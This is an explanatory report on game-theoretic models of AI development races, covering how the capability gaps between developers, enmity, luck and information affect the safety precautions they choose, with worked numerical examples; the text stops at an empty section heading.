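# How the Capability Levels of All Competing AI Developers Affect Racing and Risk

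## Unequal developers in a race: the basic ideas

An AI race is a contest in which AI developers, usually companies and sometimes states, each gain by being ahead of the others, while the systems they build put everyone at some risk. Economists and AI researchers study these races with small mathematical models, where they can change one thing at a time, such as how close a rival is or how fast news travels. Nobody can do this with the handful of real developers.

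Many of these models measure danger by the most advanced system anyone has built and ignore the developers behind. In such a model, one company far ahead of the others poses the same danger as three companies tied at its level, though the actual danger may well differ. A *capability profile* distinguishes these situations by listing the capability levels of all developers in a race, from the most to the least advanced. The highest level on the list is the *frontier*. The developer at the frontier is the *leader*, the one closest behind is the *runner-up*, and the difference in capability between two developers is a *gap*.

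### What a race model contains

A race model needs players, capability levels, payoffs, a source of danger and a standard for what counts as sensible play. Two recent papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia include all of these in a fairly simple form. In the first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms each advance by one unit of capability per unit of time until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's level is therefore the time it has spent racing. In the later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm picks any speed from zero to one and can change it at any time.

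Payoffs work the same way in both papers. At every moment, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Firms value later profits less than earlier ones, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

The *hazard* is the rate at which disaster occurs at a given moment, if it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per year. The chance of disaster in the next day is about 0.1/365, and the chance of getting through five years is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. If the hazard λ changes over time, the chance of surviving to date t is exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds), which depends only on the total hazard accumulated by then. Models differ on where the hazard comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from building something more capable (*step risk*), and it ends when both firms stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a system that has advanced beyond safety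 research stays dangerous even while its owner pauses (*state risk*).

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. It need not be a good outcome. Everyone racing can be an equilibrium even when every developer would prefer that all of them stop, because a developer that stops alone may only fall behind. Most of the models below also require *subgame perfection*, which means that the strategies must form an equilibrium from every point the race could reach, including points it would reach only after somebody's mistake. This rules out empty threats. A firm cannot scare off a rival by vowing to race whatever happens if racing would lose it money when the time came.

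### Two ways for a runner-up to matter

A close rival can change what speed is worth to the leader. One of the examples in *Racing to Ruin* shows how much. Each firm earns a share of a prize, and the prize itself grows with the firm's own capability at a rate β. The share depends on how the two capabilities compare, and a number γ measures how steeply. With these payoffs, extra capability raises a firm's profit at the proportional rate

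β + γ × (the rival's share).

Suppose the leader is at level 1.0, with β = 0.1 and γ = 2, values Fudenberg and Koh plot. The rate is roughly 0.50 against a rival at 0.3, whose share is about 20 percent, and roughly 0.90 against a rival at 0.8, whose share is about 40 percent. In this model, a firm whose rival stays at its current level should keep advancing as long as that rate exceeds the hazard. If the hazard at level 1.0 is 0.7 in both cases, the leader stops when its rival is far behind but continues when its rival is close.

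So a runner-up can matter a great deal even if it is harmless in itself. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the hazard depends only on the frontier, so even a rival with nearly equal technology adds nothing to it directly. This report calls this assumption *leader-only risk*.

Alternatively, a close rival may itself be dangerous. A second company with an almost equally capable system can have its own accident or lose control of its model. Under *profile-dependent risk*, the hazard also depends on developers behind the frontier. In their conclusion, Fudenberg and Koh call this "profile effects" and conjecture that in this case a firm that stops might encourage its rivals to race for longer.

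The two channels call for different remedies, although they are easy to confuse because a narrow gap triggers both. If close rivals matter only through payoffs, an agreement that removes the reward for being slightly ahead would solve the problem. But such an agreement would do nothing about a second dangerous system that already exists.

### Turning a profile into a risk

A model of how the hazard depends on the profile must specify how to reduce a list of levels to one number, and there are many ways to do this. We consider four rules, using the example of four developers, A to D, at levels 1.0, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.3.

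The simplest is the **highest level**, which is 1.0. This is leader-only risk, and it fits a world in which disaster happens the first time anyone crosses some unknown threshold, since later developers only reach levels that have already turned out to be safe.

The **sum of levels** is 2.85. It fits a world in which each developer is an independent source of accidents, with a hazard proportional to its capability, because independent hazards add up.

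The **number close to the leader** is how many developers are within 0.25 of the frontier, including the leader. Here it is three (A, B and C). The idea is that only near-frontier systems can do the worst damage, and each extra owner of such a system is another chance for something to go wrong.

The last rule uses the care score of **the least careful developer above a danger level**, so it needs more information than the profile contains. If the danger level is 0.7 and the developers' care scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.2 for D, the rule selects B's 0.6. D is far less careful, but its systems are still below the danger level.

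The rules come apart once the profile changes.

| Rule | Profile as given | A advances to 1.1 | B leaves the race | D catches up to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of levels | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.05 | 3.30 |
| Number within 0.25 of the leader | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Lowest care above level 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

D's catching up doesn't change the risk under the highest-level rule, but under the other three it raises the risk more than any other change in the table. When A advances to 1.1, B and C drop out of the count of close rivals, so building a more dangerous system appears to lower the risk from three to one. The count therefore can't serve as a hazard by itself and has to multiply something that rises with the frontier. The sum can also mislead, because ten developers at level 0.3 add up to 3.0, more than the original profile, although none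 of them is anywhere near the frontier. The care rule gives the same answer for one reckless developer above the danger level as for six. A realistic hazard would probably combine these measures, but it is hard to say in what proportions.

### Leaders and followers in patent races

Long before anyone modelled AI races, economists worked out how leaders and followers behave in *patent races*, in which firms spend money on research and the first to make a discovery takes the whole prize. Because these models contain no shared disaster, they isolate the payoff channel, through which a close rival affects the leader by changing how much speed is worth.

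In the early models, no firm could be ahead of another. Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), explains that these models assumed a firm's past research had no bearing on its future chances of making the discovery. A firm with ten years of research therefore had the same chances as a new firm making the same effort, so there was no gap between them for either to respond to.

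*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which each firm's chance of discovery per unit of time rises with the time it has already spent on research. Research costs a fixed amount per unit of time. One firm alone would make a profit, but if two firms both stayed in until the discovery, both would lose money. Under these assumptions, the firm that started earlier, even slightly, stays in, and the other quits at once.

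The argument works backwards from a later point in the race. With enough experience, a firm's prospects are so good that it would stay in even if its rival never left. The firm that started earlier reaches that level first. The follower, which hasn't reached it, then faces an expected loss and must leave. But if the follower is going to leave at that point, the money it spends on getting there is wasted, so it should leave now. This holds even if the follower's chance of winning by luck is nearly as good as the leader's. The paper's term for this is *ε-preemption*, where ε is the usual mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount.

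Competition survives if *leapfrogging* is possible, meaning that the follower has a real chance of becoming the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues find two sources of leapfrogging. Research may come in stages, so that a lucky follower completes the first stage early and jumps ahead. Or firms may learn of each other's progress late, so that a follower can speed up before the leader notices. In their model of delayed information, each firm advances zero, one or two steps per period and learns its rival's choice only afterwards. Near the end of the race, level firms both advance two steps per period. If one firm is a step behind, it randomises between quitting and advancing two steps, and the leader randomises between one step and two so that the follower can't predict its pace. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader finishes at the slow pace. A more valuable prize makes level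 firms keep up the fast pace for longer, but it doesn't induce a follower two steps behind to keep racing.

*Transparency* is how quickly developers learn what their rivals have done. As the delay shrinks to zero, a follower in a patent race keeps competing only if it is exactly level with the leader. Transparency therefore discourages followers and lets the leader slow down.

#### A follower decides whether to continue

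A textbook example in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) illustrates the follower's problem. Two players take turns moving towards a finishing line, and the first to reach it wins a prize worth 6.5. On each turn, a player can stay put for free, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. Taking two steps in one turn costs 4, while taking them over two turns costs 2, so a player alone on the track would always take single steps.

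The leader is two steps from the line, the follower is three steps away, and it is the follower's turn.

- If the follower takes two steps, it is one step from the line and has spent 4. The leader, facing defeat on the next turn, now takes two steps, pays 4 and wins a net 2.5. The follower ends with −4.
- If it takes one step, it is two steps from the line, close enough to win on its next turn. The leader again takes two steps and wins. The follower ends with −1.
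- If it stays put, it ends with 0.

The follower can work out that the leader would sprint if challenged, so its best choice is to stay put. The leader then doesn't have to sprint and can cover the distance in single steps, which uses up 2 in total and leaves it with 4.5.

If the follower is one step closer, both developers are two steps from the finish. When it has the move, the follower pays 4 to finish the race and nets 2.5. Being one step closer therefore changes its best choice from giving up to racing at full speed.

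The deterrent depends on whether the leader can pay for a sprint, even though it will probably never run one. Osborne notes that a limit on a player's debt may change the outcome even if the player would never have come near it. A leader that is short of money is therefore easier to challenge than its position suggests.

#### What "ahead" means

Osborne's game simplifies the one in Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985). In the full version, players can cover any distance they are willing to pay for, and they may differ in their distance from the finish line, how much they value the prize, how patient they are and how efficiently they turn money into progress. These four factors together determine whether a player is far enough ahead to make its rival quit. A player farther from the finish line can therefore make its rival quit if it values the prize enough,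 because the rival knows that player would outdo any reasonable effort. Competition changes the winner's behaviour only if the players are closely matched on the four factors combined, and even then only on the first move. Vickers adds that the result extends to any number of players.

For developers A to D, this means that whether B keeps competing hard depends on what it stands to gain and how much money it has, as well as on the gap of 0.2 between A and B.

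In these games, the follower quits outright partly because everyone can foresee who will win. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) makes progress depend partly on luck. In its model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower draws level. In a related tug-of-war model in Vickers's thesis, the prize goes to the first player to get a set number of stages ahead, so only the gap matters. Effort drops markedly once one player has a lead, though neither stops completely.

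A patent race ends when someone wins, whereas real technologies keep improving. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) models firms that innovate repeatedly, where a laggard must catch up with the best existing technology before it can compete for the lead. Level firms have a strong motive to innovate because they want to escape competition with each other. In the model, a little imitation almost always speeds up growth because it brings firms level more often, but too much imitation slows growth. Growth economists treat faster growth as a benefit, but in an AI race faster progress brings dangerous capabilities sooner, so helping laggards copy the leader may have a downside that these models were not designed to measure.

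Laboratory evidence for these ideas is patchy. Daniel Zizzo tested the 1987 theory with human subjects in *Racing with uncertainty*, a working paper that reuses its title. Tied competitors invested more as the end approached, but Zizzo suspected that this reflected a general habit of investing more with progress. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and followers did not give up as the gap widened. A later experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that average effort was highest among tied players. There is thus some support for the claim that competitors try harder when they are close, but the claim that followers give up did badly in Zizzo's test, so it would be risky to count on a real runner-up dropping out.

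There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. A follower quits a patent race to save money, but in Fudenberg and Koh's two AI models development has no direct cost, so quitting saves nothing. Only the fear of disaster can make a follower stop. Under leader-only risk, even that fear gives it little reason to stop, because its progress raises its profits and adds nothing to the hazard until it reaches the frontier. Under profile-dependent risk, catching up itself adds to the hazard.

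## The lead over the runner-up and the leader's choice of safety

A close rival makes the leader of a patent race work harder, and in an AI race it may also make the leader less careful, because precautions take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off between speed and caution, and several later models start from it. The paper was first published as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then, in 2016, in the journal *AI & Society*.

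### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

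Taking full precautions lowers any team's score by exactly one point, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, most gaps between teams are far larger than what a team could gain by dropping its precautions. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by being slightly more reckless.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

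*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) traces enmity to two sources, existing rivalry and the harm that losing would do, so enmity can be high without hatred. Even bitter enemies would probably not sacrifice much safety in a race to build a next-generation fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm.

### When the runner-up would undercut the leader

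Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ and has chosen safety s.

If the runner-up accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, the value of a rival's success times the chance that the leader's AI works. To win instead, it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its safety must be just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then also just below s − Δ. Undercutting therefore pays if

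s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can get without provoking this, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give this result and justify it briefly, arguing that when the leader's safety is Δ/e, the runner-up's gain from winning doesn't make up for the extra risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the same formula as a special case of a more general model and find that the runner-up's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's. When the gap is smaller than e, these safety levels make the two scores equal. The leader still wins, but it would lose if it took any further precaution.

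In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the runner-up affects the risk only through payoffs. Yet the risk depends on the size of the leader's lead, not on how advanced the leader is. A leader at level 10 takes the same risk as a leader at level 1 if each is 0.2 ahead.

### Removing developers from the race

Developers A to D again have capability levels of 1.0, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. A leads B by 0.2, so A chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the disaster risk is 60 percent.

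| Who leaves | Gap between the top two | Winner's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.20 | 0.4 | 60% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| B and C | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0% |
| A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |

C is almost as capable as B, but nothing changes if only C leaves. C would undercut A only if A's safety rose above 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and the threat from B keeps it at 0.4. If B leaves instead, C becomes the threat, and the risk falls only to 50 percent. If C then leaves too, the nearest rival is D, which is so far behind that A can take every precaution and still win. A regulator would therefore have to stop both B and C to remove the whole risk, and would achieve little or nothing by stopping only one.

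The last row is more worrying. If A drops out, perhaps out of concern for safety, the risk rises to 90 percent, only because the two developers now in front, B and C, are nearly tied. The effect that Fudenberg and Koh conjecture is different, since it requires runners-up to be dangerous in themselves.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but in this example the effect on risk depends on which teams merge. If A absorbs B and stays at 1.0, the risk falls to 50 percent. If B and C pool their talent and reach 0.9, A's lead halves and the risk rises to 80 percent.

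Under the formula, the risk falls to 40 percent if A advances to 1.1, because the model doesn't treat more capable systems as more dangerous. That is a serious omission if the worst accidents require the most advanced systems.

### Why more teams mean smaller gaps

If n capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ, they cut that range into n + 1 pieces, all with the same average length. The gap between the top two is one of these pieces, so it averages μ/(n + 1). With μ = 1, that is 1/3 for two developers, 1/5 for four and 1/11 for ten. A's lead of 0.2 over B is the average for four developers.

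If μ is no larger than e, the gap can never exceed e. The leader's average safety is then the average gap divided by e, and the disaster risk is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

If μ is larger than e, the leader's gap is sometimes bigger than it needs for full safety, and the surplus doesn't reduce the risk further. The risk is then higher than this expression by (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n). With this term included, μ = 1 and e = 0.5 give a risk of 42 percent for two teams, 61 percent for four and 82 percent for ten.

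So extra teams add danger by making it more likely that somebody is close to the leader. In a particular race, a newcomer may change nothing. A fifth developer with a random capability between 0 and 1 has an 80 percent chance of landing below B, where it has no effect on A's choice. (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have since found a separate effect, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).)

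### What the teams know

The formula min(1, Δ/e) assumes that capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own.

A team with no information has a 1/n chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the team gains εes/μ. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so the team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if that number exceeds 1. In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought that real AI research was close to this case, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

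A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

The paper's formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
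| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own, also learning their rivals' raises the risk when capability matters a lot (μ = 4) and lowers it when μ and enmity are both low, as in the first row.

This is because, when capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^n. When capabilities are public, a runner-up close behind is enough to make the winner reckless, and the chance of such a close race shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ.

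Adding teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether capabilities are public or private. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8 to 19 percent if capabilities are public, but lowers it from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent if they are private. The risk falls in the private case because, with more teams, it is less likely that all of them are weak.

Making capability levels public raises the leader's safety when its lead is wide and lowers it when its lead is narrow. If A knows only its own level of 1.0 and that its three rivals drew from the same range, it chooses a safety of 0.4. It happens to make the same choice when it can see that B is at 0.8. Seeing B at 0.9 would cut A's safety to 0.2, and seeing both B and C at 0.3 would let A raise it to 1.

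Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing more information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy otherwise. But they acknowledge that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements between teams need. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that openness becomes the safer policy once luck plays a large enough part in who wins.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Each team in the model moves only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the end of a ratchet, in which every team trims its safety a little in response to the others, but they model only the end point. No team can see a rival slow down and then do the same, so, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, questions about monitoring and coordination over time don't arise. Capabilities are also fixed, so a runner-up can reduce its safety but can't catch up. This matters because knowledge grows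 over time in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), and there a hostile laggard that is not too far behind may be more dangerous before it catches up than after.

The developer with the highest score is also certain to win, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a strong assumption. A runner-up can therefore turn certain defeat into certain victory with one small cut in safety. If luck also plays a part, the same cut only slightly improves the odds of winning, so the runner-up has less reason to make it.

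Another objection concerns the payoffs. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that must each race or pause, and they present it as a departure from the earlier model that losing control of AI can be worse than losing the race. But the earlier model already allows this whenever enmity is below 1. In their version, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a disaster −C. Stretching that scale so that disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is still worth 1 gives an enmity of

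e = W/(1 + C).

A winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with C = 1 therefore has an enmity of 0.5, the value used for A to D. If the developers came to believe that C is 4, enmity would fall to 0.2, and A's lead of 0.2 would be just enough for full safety. The danger in this model therefore depends heavily on how bad developers believe a disaster would be. A developer that thinks a disaster would probably not be very bad is a dangerous competitor even if it has no ill will toward its rivals.

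For runners-up, the most important assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues defend it in a footnote, arguing that a team whose reckless AI causes a disaster first has in effect won the race. This argument doesn't cover the case where a safe first AI is followed by an unsafe second one. Roussel and colleagues list that case among the limitations of their own model, since a loser may well keep building.

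With A to D, the omission could be large. B's safety is half of A's, or 0.2. If B finishes its system after A's has worked, and the two risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent. The disaster risk is then 92 percent instead of 60. This is probably too pessimistic about B, which has less reason to hurry once it has lost. But the calculation also holds A's choice fixed, and A may become less careful if its precautions alone no longer determine the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when they let overall safety depend on both sides. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, and in their simulations the risk rises as the loser's share of the responsibility grows.

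### Sharing the prize

If enmity drives the leader to cut corners on safety, one remedy is to make losing less painful. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms sign a binding promise to donate a large part of any extraordinary future profits. The threshold would be very high. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives the example of a single company generating 1 percent of the world's GDP.

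Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the Armstrong model. The winner donates a share τ of its prize. Firms value these donations less than money they keep, and a number d, on the same scale as enmity, measures how much less. If d is 0.4, a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to the firm. Since the donated part goes to the same causes whoever wins, the firms compete only for the rest, and enmity falls from e to

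e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose A to D all sign the clause, with e = 0.5 and d = 0.4. If they pledge half the prize, enmity falls to about 0.31, A's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and the disaster risk drops from 60 to 36 percent. If they pledge 71 percent, enmity falls to 0.2 and A can take full precautions. Without the clause, A had only a 40 percent chance of a prize, so its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 even though it gives most of the prize away. B's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.57.

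A leader that knows its position will accept a clause strong enough to make it fully safe if d is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety without the clause. The limit for A is 0.71, so A would sign even if it liked the chosen causes less than a victory by B. But if B and C had already left the race, A would be fully safe anyway and would lose money by signing. The offer therefore appeals to leaders with a rival close behind, which would not be fully safe without it.

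Firms can also sign an agreement before they know who is ahead. With two firms, e = 0.5 and μ = 2, Bova and colleagues find that both would pledge the entire prize if d is at most about 0.4. They also find that firms would rarely want to leave the agreement after learning their positions, although the leader might push for a weaker one.

Getting every firm to sign is harder than the payoffs suggest, because a firm that stays out would still enjoy the safety that the others pay for. Bova and colleagues address this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor joins, which gives each one a veto. Enforcement is also a problem, since a firm that has just won the race may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. They leave races with several winners to future work, so their analysis of the clause still relies on the assumption that only one firm's AI can do harm.

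Actual pledges are much smaller than those in these examples. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. A pledge of one company's shares differs from a promise by all competitors to give up part of the prize, but even if A, B, C and D all pledged 5 percent of the prize, the disaster risk in the example would fall only from 60 to about 59 percent.

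## Races between two states: falling behind, catching up and knowing the gap

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a runner-up can make up a gap only by cutting safety, and whoever has the higher score always wins. Three later models, all about rival countries, drop one or both of these assumptions. In all three, enmity makes a race more dangerous, but a narrow gap doesn't always.

### A runner-up that may catch up

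In the model of Stafford and colleagues, knowledge has three levels, and in every period each state below the top has the same chance of moving up one. A state can deploy its technology at any time. At level 1 it can deploy only a crude version. At level 2 it can deploy either a powerful version that it has only just learned to build or a version that is no more capable than the crude one but that it now understands much better. At level 3 its technology is safe and reliable. Deploying before level 3 may win the race, cause a disaster or simply fail, in which case the race goes on.

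Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, which is the earlier scale with 1 subtracted from every payoff. The danger no longer depends on the leader alone, because a hasty attempt by the runner-up can also cause a disaster before anyone has won.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the runner-up at level 1. With values in the range of one of the draft's examples, a state that deploys the newest version it can build runs an 11 percent risk of disaster, and deploying the version one level below cuts the risk to 1 percent. An attempt with crude capability has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, either in a win or in disaster. The runner-up's attempt therefore has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster.

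An attempt is very risky for the runner-up, but if it waits, the leader can make attempts of its own. If enmity is 0.9, the runner-up loses 0.91 on average when the leader's attempt settles the race, because it is nearly always defeated. It loses only 0.79 when its own attempt settles the race, so it takes the risk. If enmity is 0.6, the runner-up loses 0.63 when the leader's attempt settles the race, and it prefers to wait.

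If the runner-up reaches level 2, it can make an equally capable attempt with a disaster risk of 1 percent instead of 11. Catching up therefore makes a desperate state safer. Solving the model with these values, and a 1 percent chance of new knowledge per period, gives these risks for the whole race:

| Enmity | One state ahead | Both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 7% |
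| 0.9 | 41% | 7% |

The zeros in the first row come from comparing waiting with making a cautious attempt now. If two states at the same capability level both wait, they have equal chances of reaching level 3 first, so each expects to lose e/2, where e is enmity. A cautious attempt now has a 14 percent chance of sparing a state that loss, but it adds a 1 percent risk of disaster. It is worthwhile only if 0.14 × e/2 is more than 0.01, which requires e to be above about 0.14.

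The runner-up cuts more corners than the leader only if it is hostile enough and has a decent chance of winning. A state whose technology is too crude to win gives up, and the race is at its safest. The race is most dangerous when a capable, hostile state is slightly too far behind to compete safely. Such a runner-up may also make the leader less careful, since the leader can prevent the disaster the runner-up might cause by winning first.

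Easing the trade-off between safety and performance can make the race more dangerous. In another of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3, a cautious attempt carries a 5 percent risk, and one state starts ahead. If the newest version carries a 22 percent risk, both states wait, and the risk for the whole race is about 4 percent. If safety research cuts the newest version's risk to 19 percent, states that draw level would deploy it, so the leader makes cautious attempts at once to avoid ending up in that position. The overall risk rises to about 10 percent. At 16 percent, both states deploy their newest version immediately, and the overall risk is about 17 percent. Further improvements reliably make the race safer only from that point on.

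Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*. It matters less between bitter enemies, who would deploy dangerous technology anyway and so benefit from any improvement in its safety.

These are best-case figures because, where the model has several equilibria, the draft reports the one with the lowest risk. Real states might settle on a riskier one. The model also leaves out the cost of research, so no state drops out to save money.

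If catching up can make the runner-up more careful, the leader might want to help it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the runner-up agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two states.

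### When a small lead decides the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep capabilities fixed but let luck help to determine the winner. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level, and state 1 beats state 2 with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. In a decisive race, a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, both states have an even chance whatever they do. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 model.

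Two equally capable states choose less safety when decisiveness, m, is higher. If both have chosen safety level s and one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is enmity, so the state gains mεes/4 on average. But it has an even chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut lowers its payoff by ε, an average loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 2/(me), which is the safety level both states choose. With enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.8 if m is 5 and 0.4 if m is 10.

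For states that aren't level, the equations need a numerical solution. With enmity still at 0.5 and capabilities public, the disaster risks are:

| Decisiveness | Level states | Leader ahead by 0.2 | Leader ahead by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% | 2% |
| No luck | 100% | 60% | 0% |

Luck makes close races much safer, because skipping precautions no longer guarantees victory. It makes very unequal races slightly more dangerous, because the runner-up, which takes fewer precautions, sometimes wins. Luck also makes the size of the gap matter less. Moving from a tie to a lead of 0.2 cuts the risk by 40 percentage points without luck, but by only 5 points if m is 5.

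These figures assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also present a version in which the loser's precautions matter. If both states' precautions count equally and m is 10, the safety of equally capable states falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises from 60 to 70 percent.

### What happens when the gap becomes public

Revealing capabilities makes states more careful if they turn out to be far apart and less careful if they turn out to be nearly level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second effect is stronger when capability matters a lot. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) attribute this to two extreme assumptions: that the better performer is certain to win and that only the winner creates risk. Relaxing the first assumption is enough to reverse the result.

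As luck becomes more important, states that know they are nearly level quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because a weak one still suspects that it is behind and takes risks, and luck gives it a better chance of winning. In the published example, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information if m is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. As in the 2013 model, complete ignorance is safest, but serious competitors can hardly remain that ignorant.

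Luck still plays a fairly small part when m is 6. If one of two equally capable states took every precaution and the other took none, the second would win about 400 times out of 401. In this example, openness is the safer policy unless skipping precautions almost guarantees a win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low in a new field and rises as the path becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US to forecast accurately how long the work would take. This suggests that states should be open early in a race and secretive near the end. That advice is awkward because a state can't take back what it has already revealed.

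The article's historical cases only weakly support the model. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US, wrongly believing that it was far behind, quickly built up its missiles. By 1961 the US had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Openness might have prevented this buildup, but much of that race consisted of making more of an existing weapon, while the model is about inventing a new one. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, revealed a small gap and prompted the US to speed up its programme, as the model predicts. The Manhattan Project fits less well. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, but Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was apparent.

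A developer can also reveal its position unintentionally. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that finds proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning helps others defend themselves, but a rival may also infer from it that the company is ahead, since advanced projects produce more such findings. If the rival can still catch up, it may accelerate, but learning that the lead is insurmountable would discourage it. Companies that could still lose their lead therefore stay silent more often. However, if a company's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even when they speed up the rival, because it would stay silent if it expected them to increase the risk.

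### A pause between a leader and a runner-up

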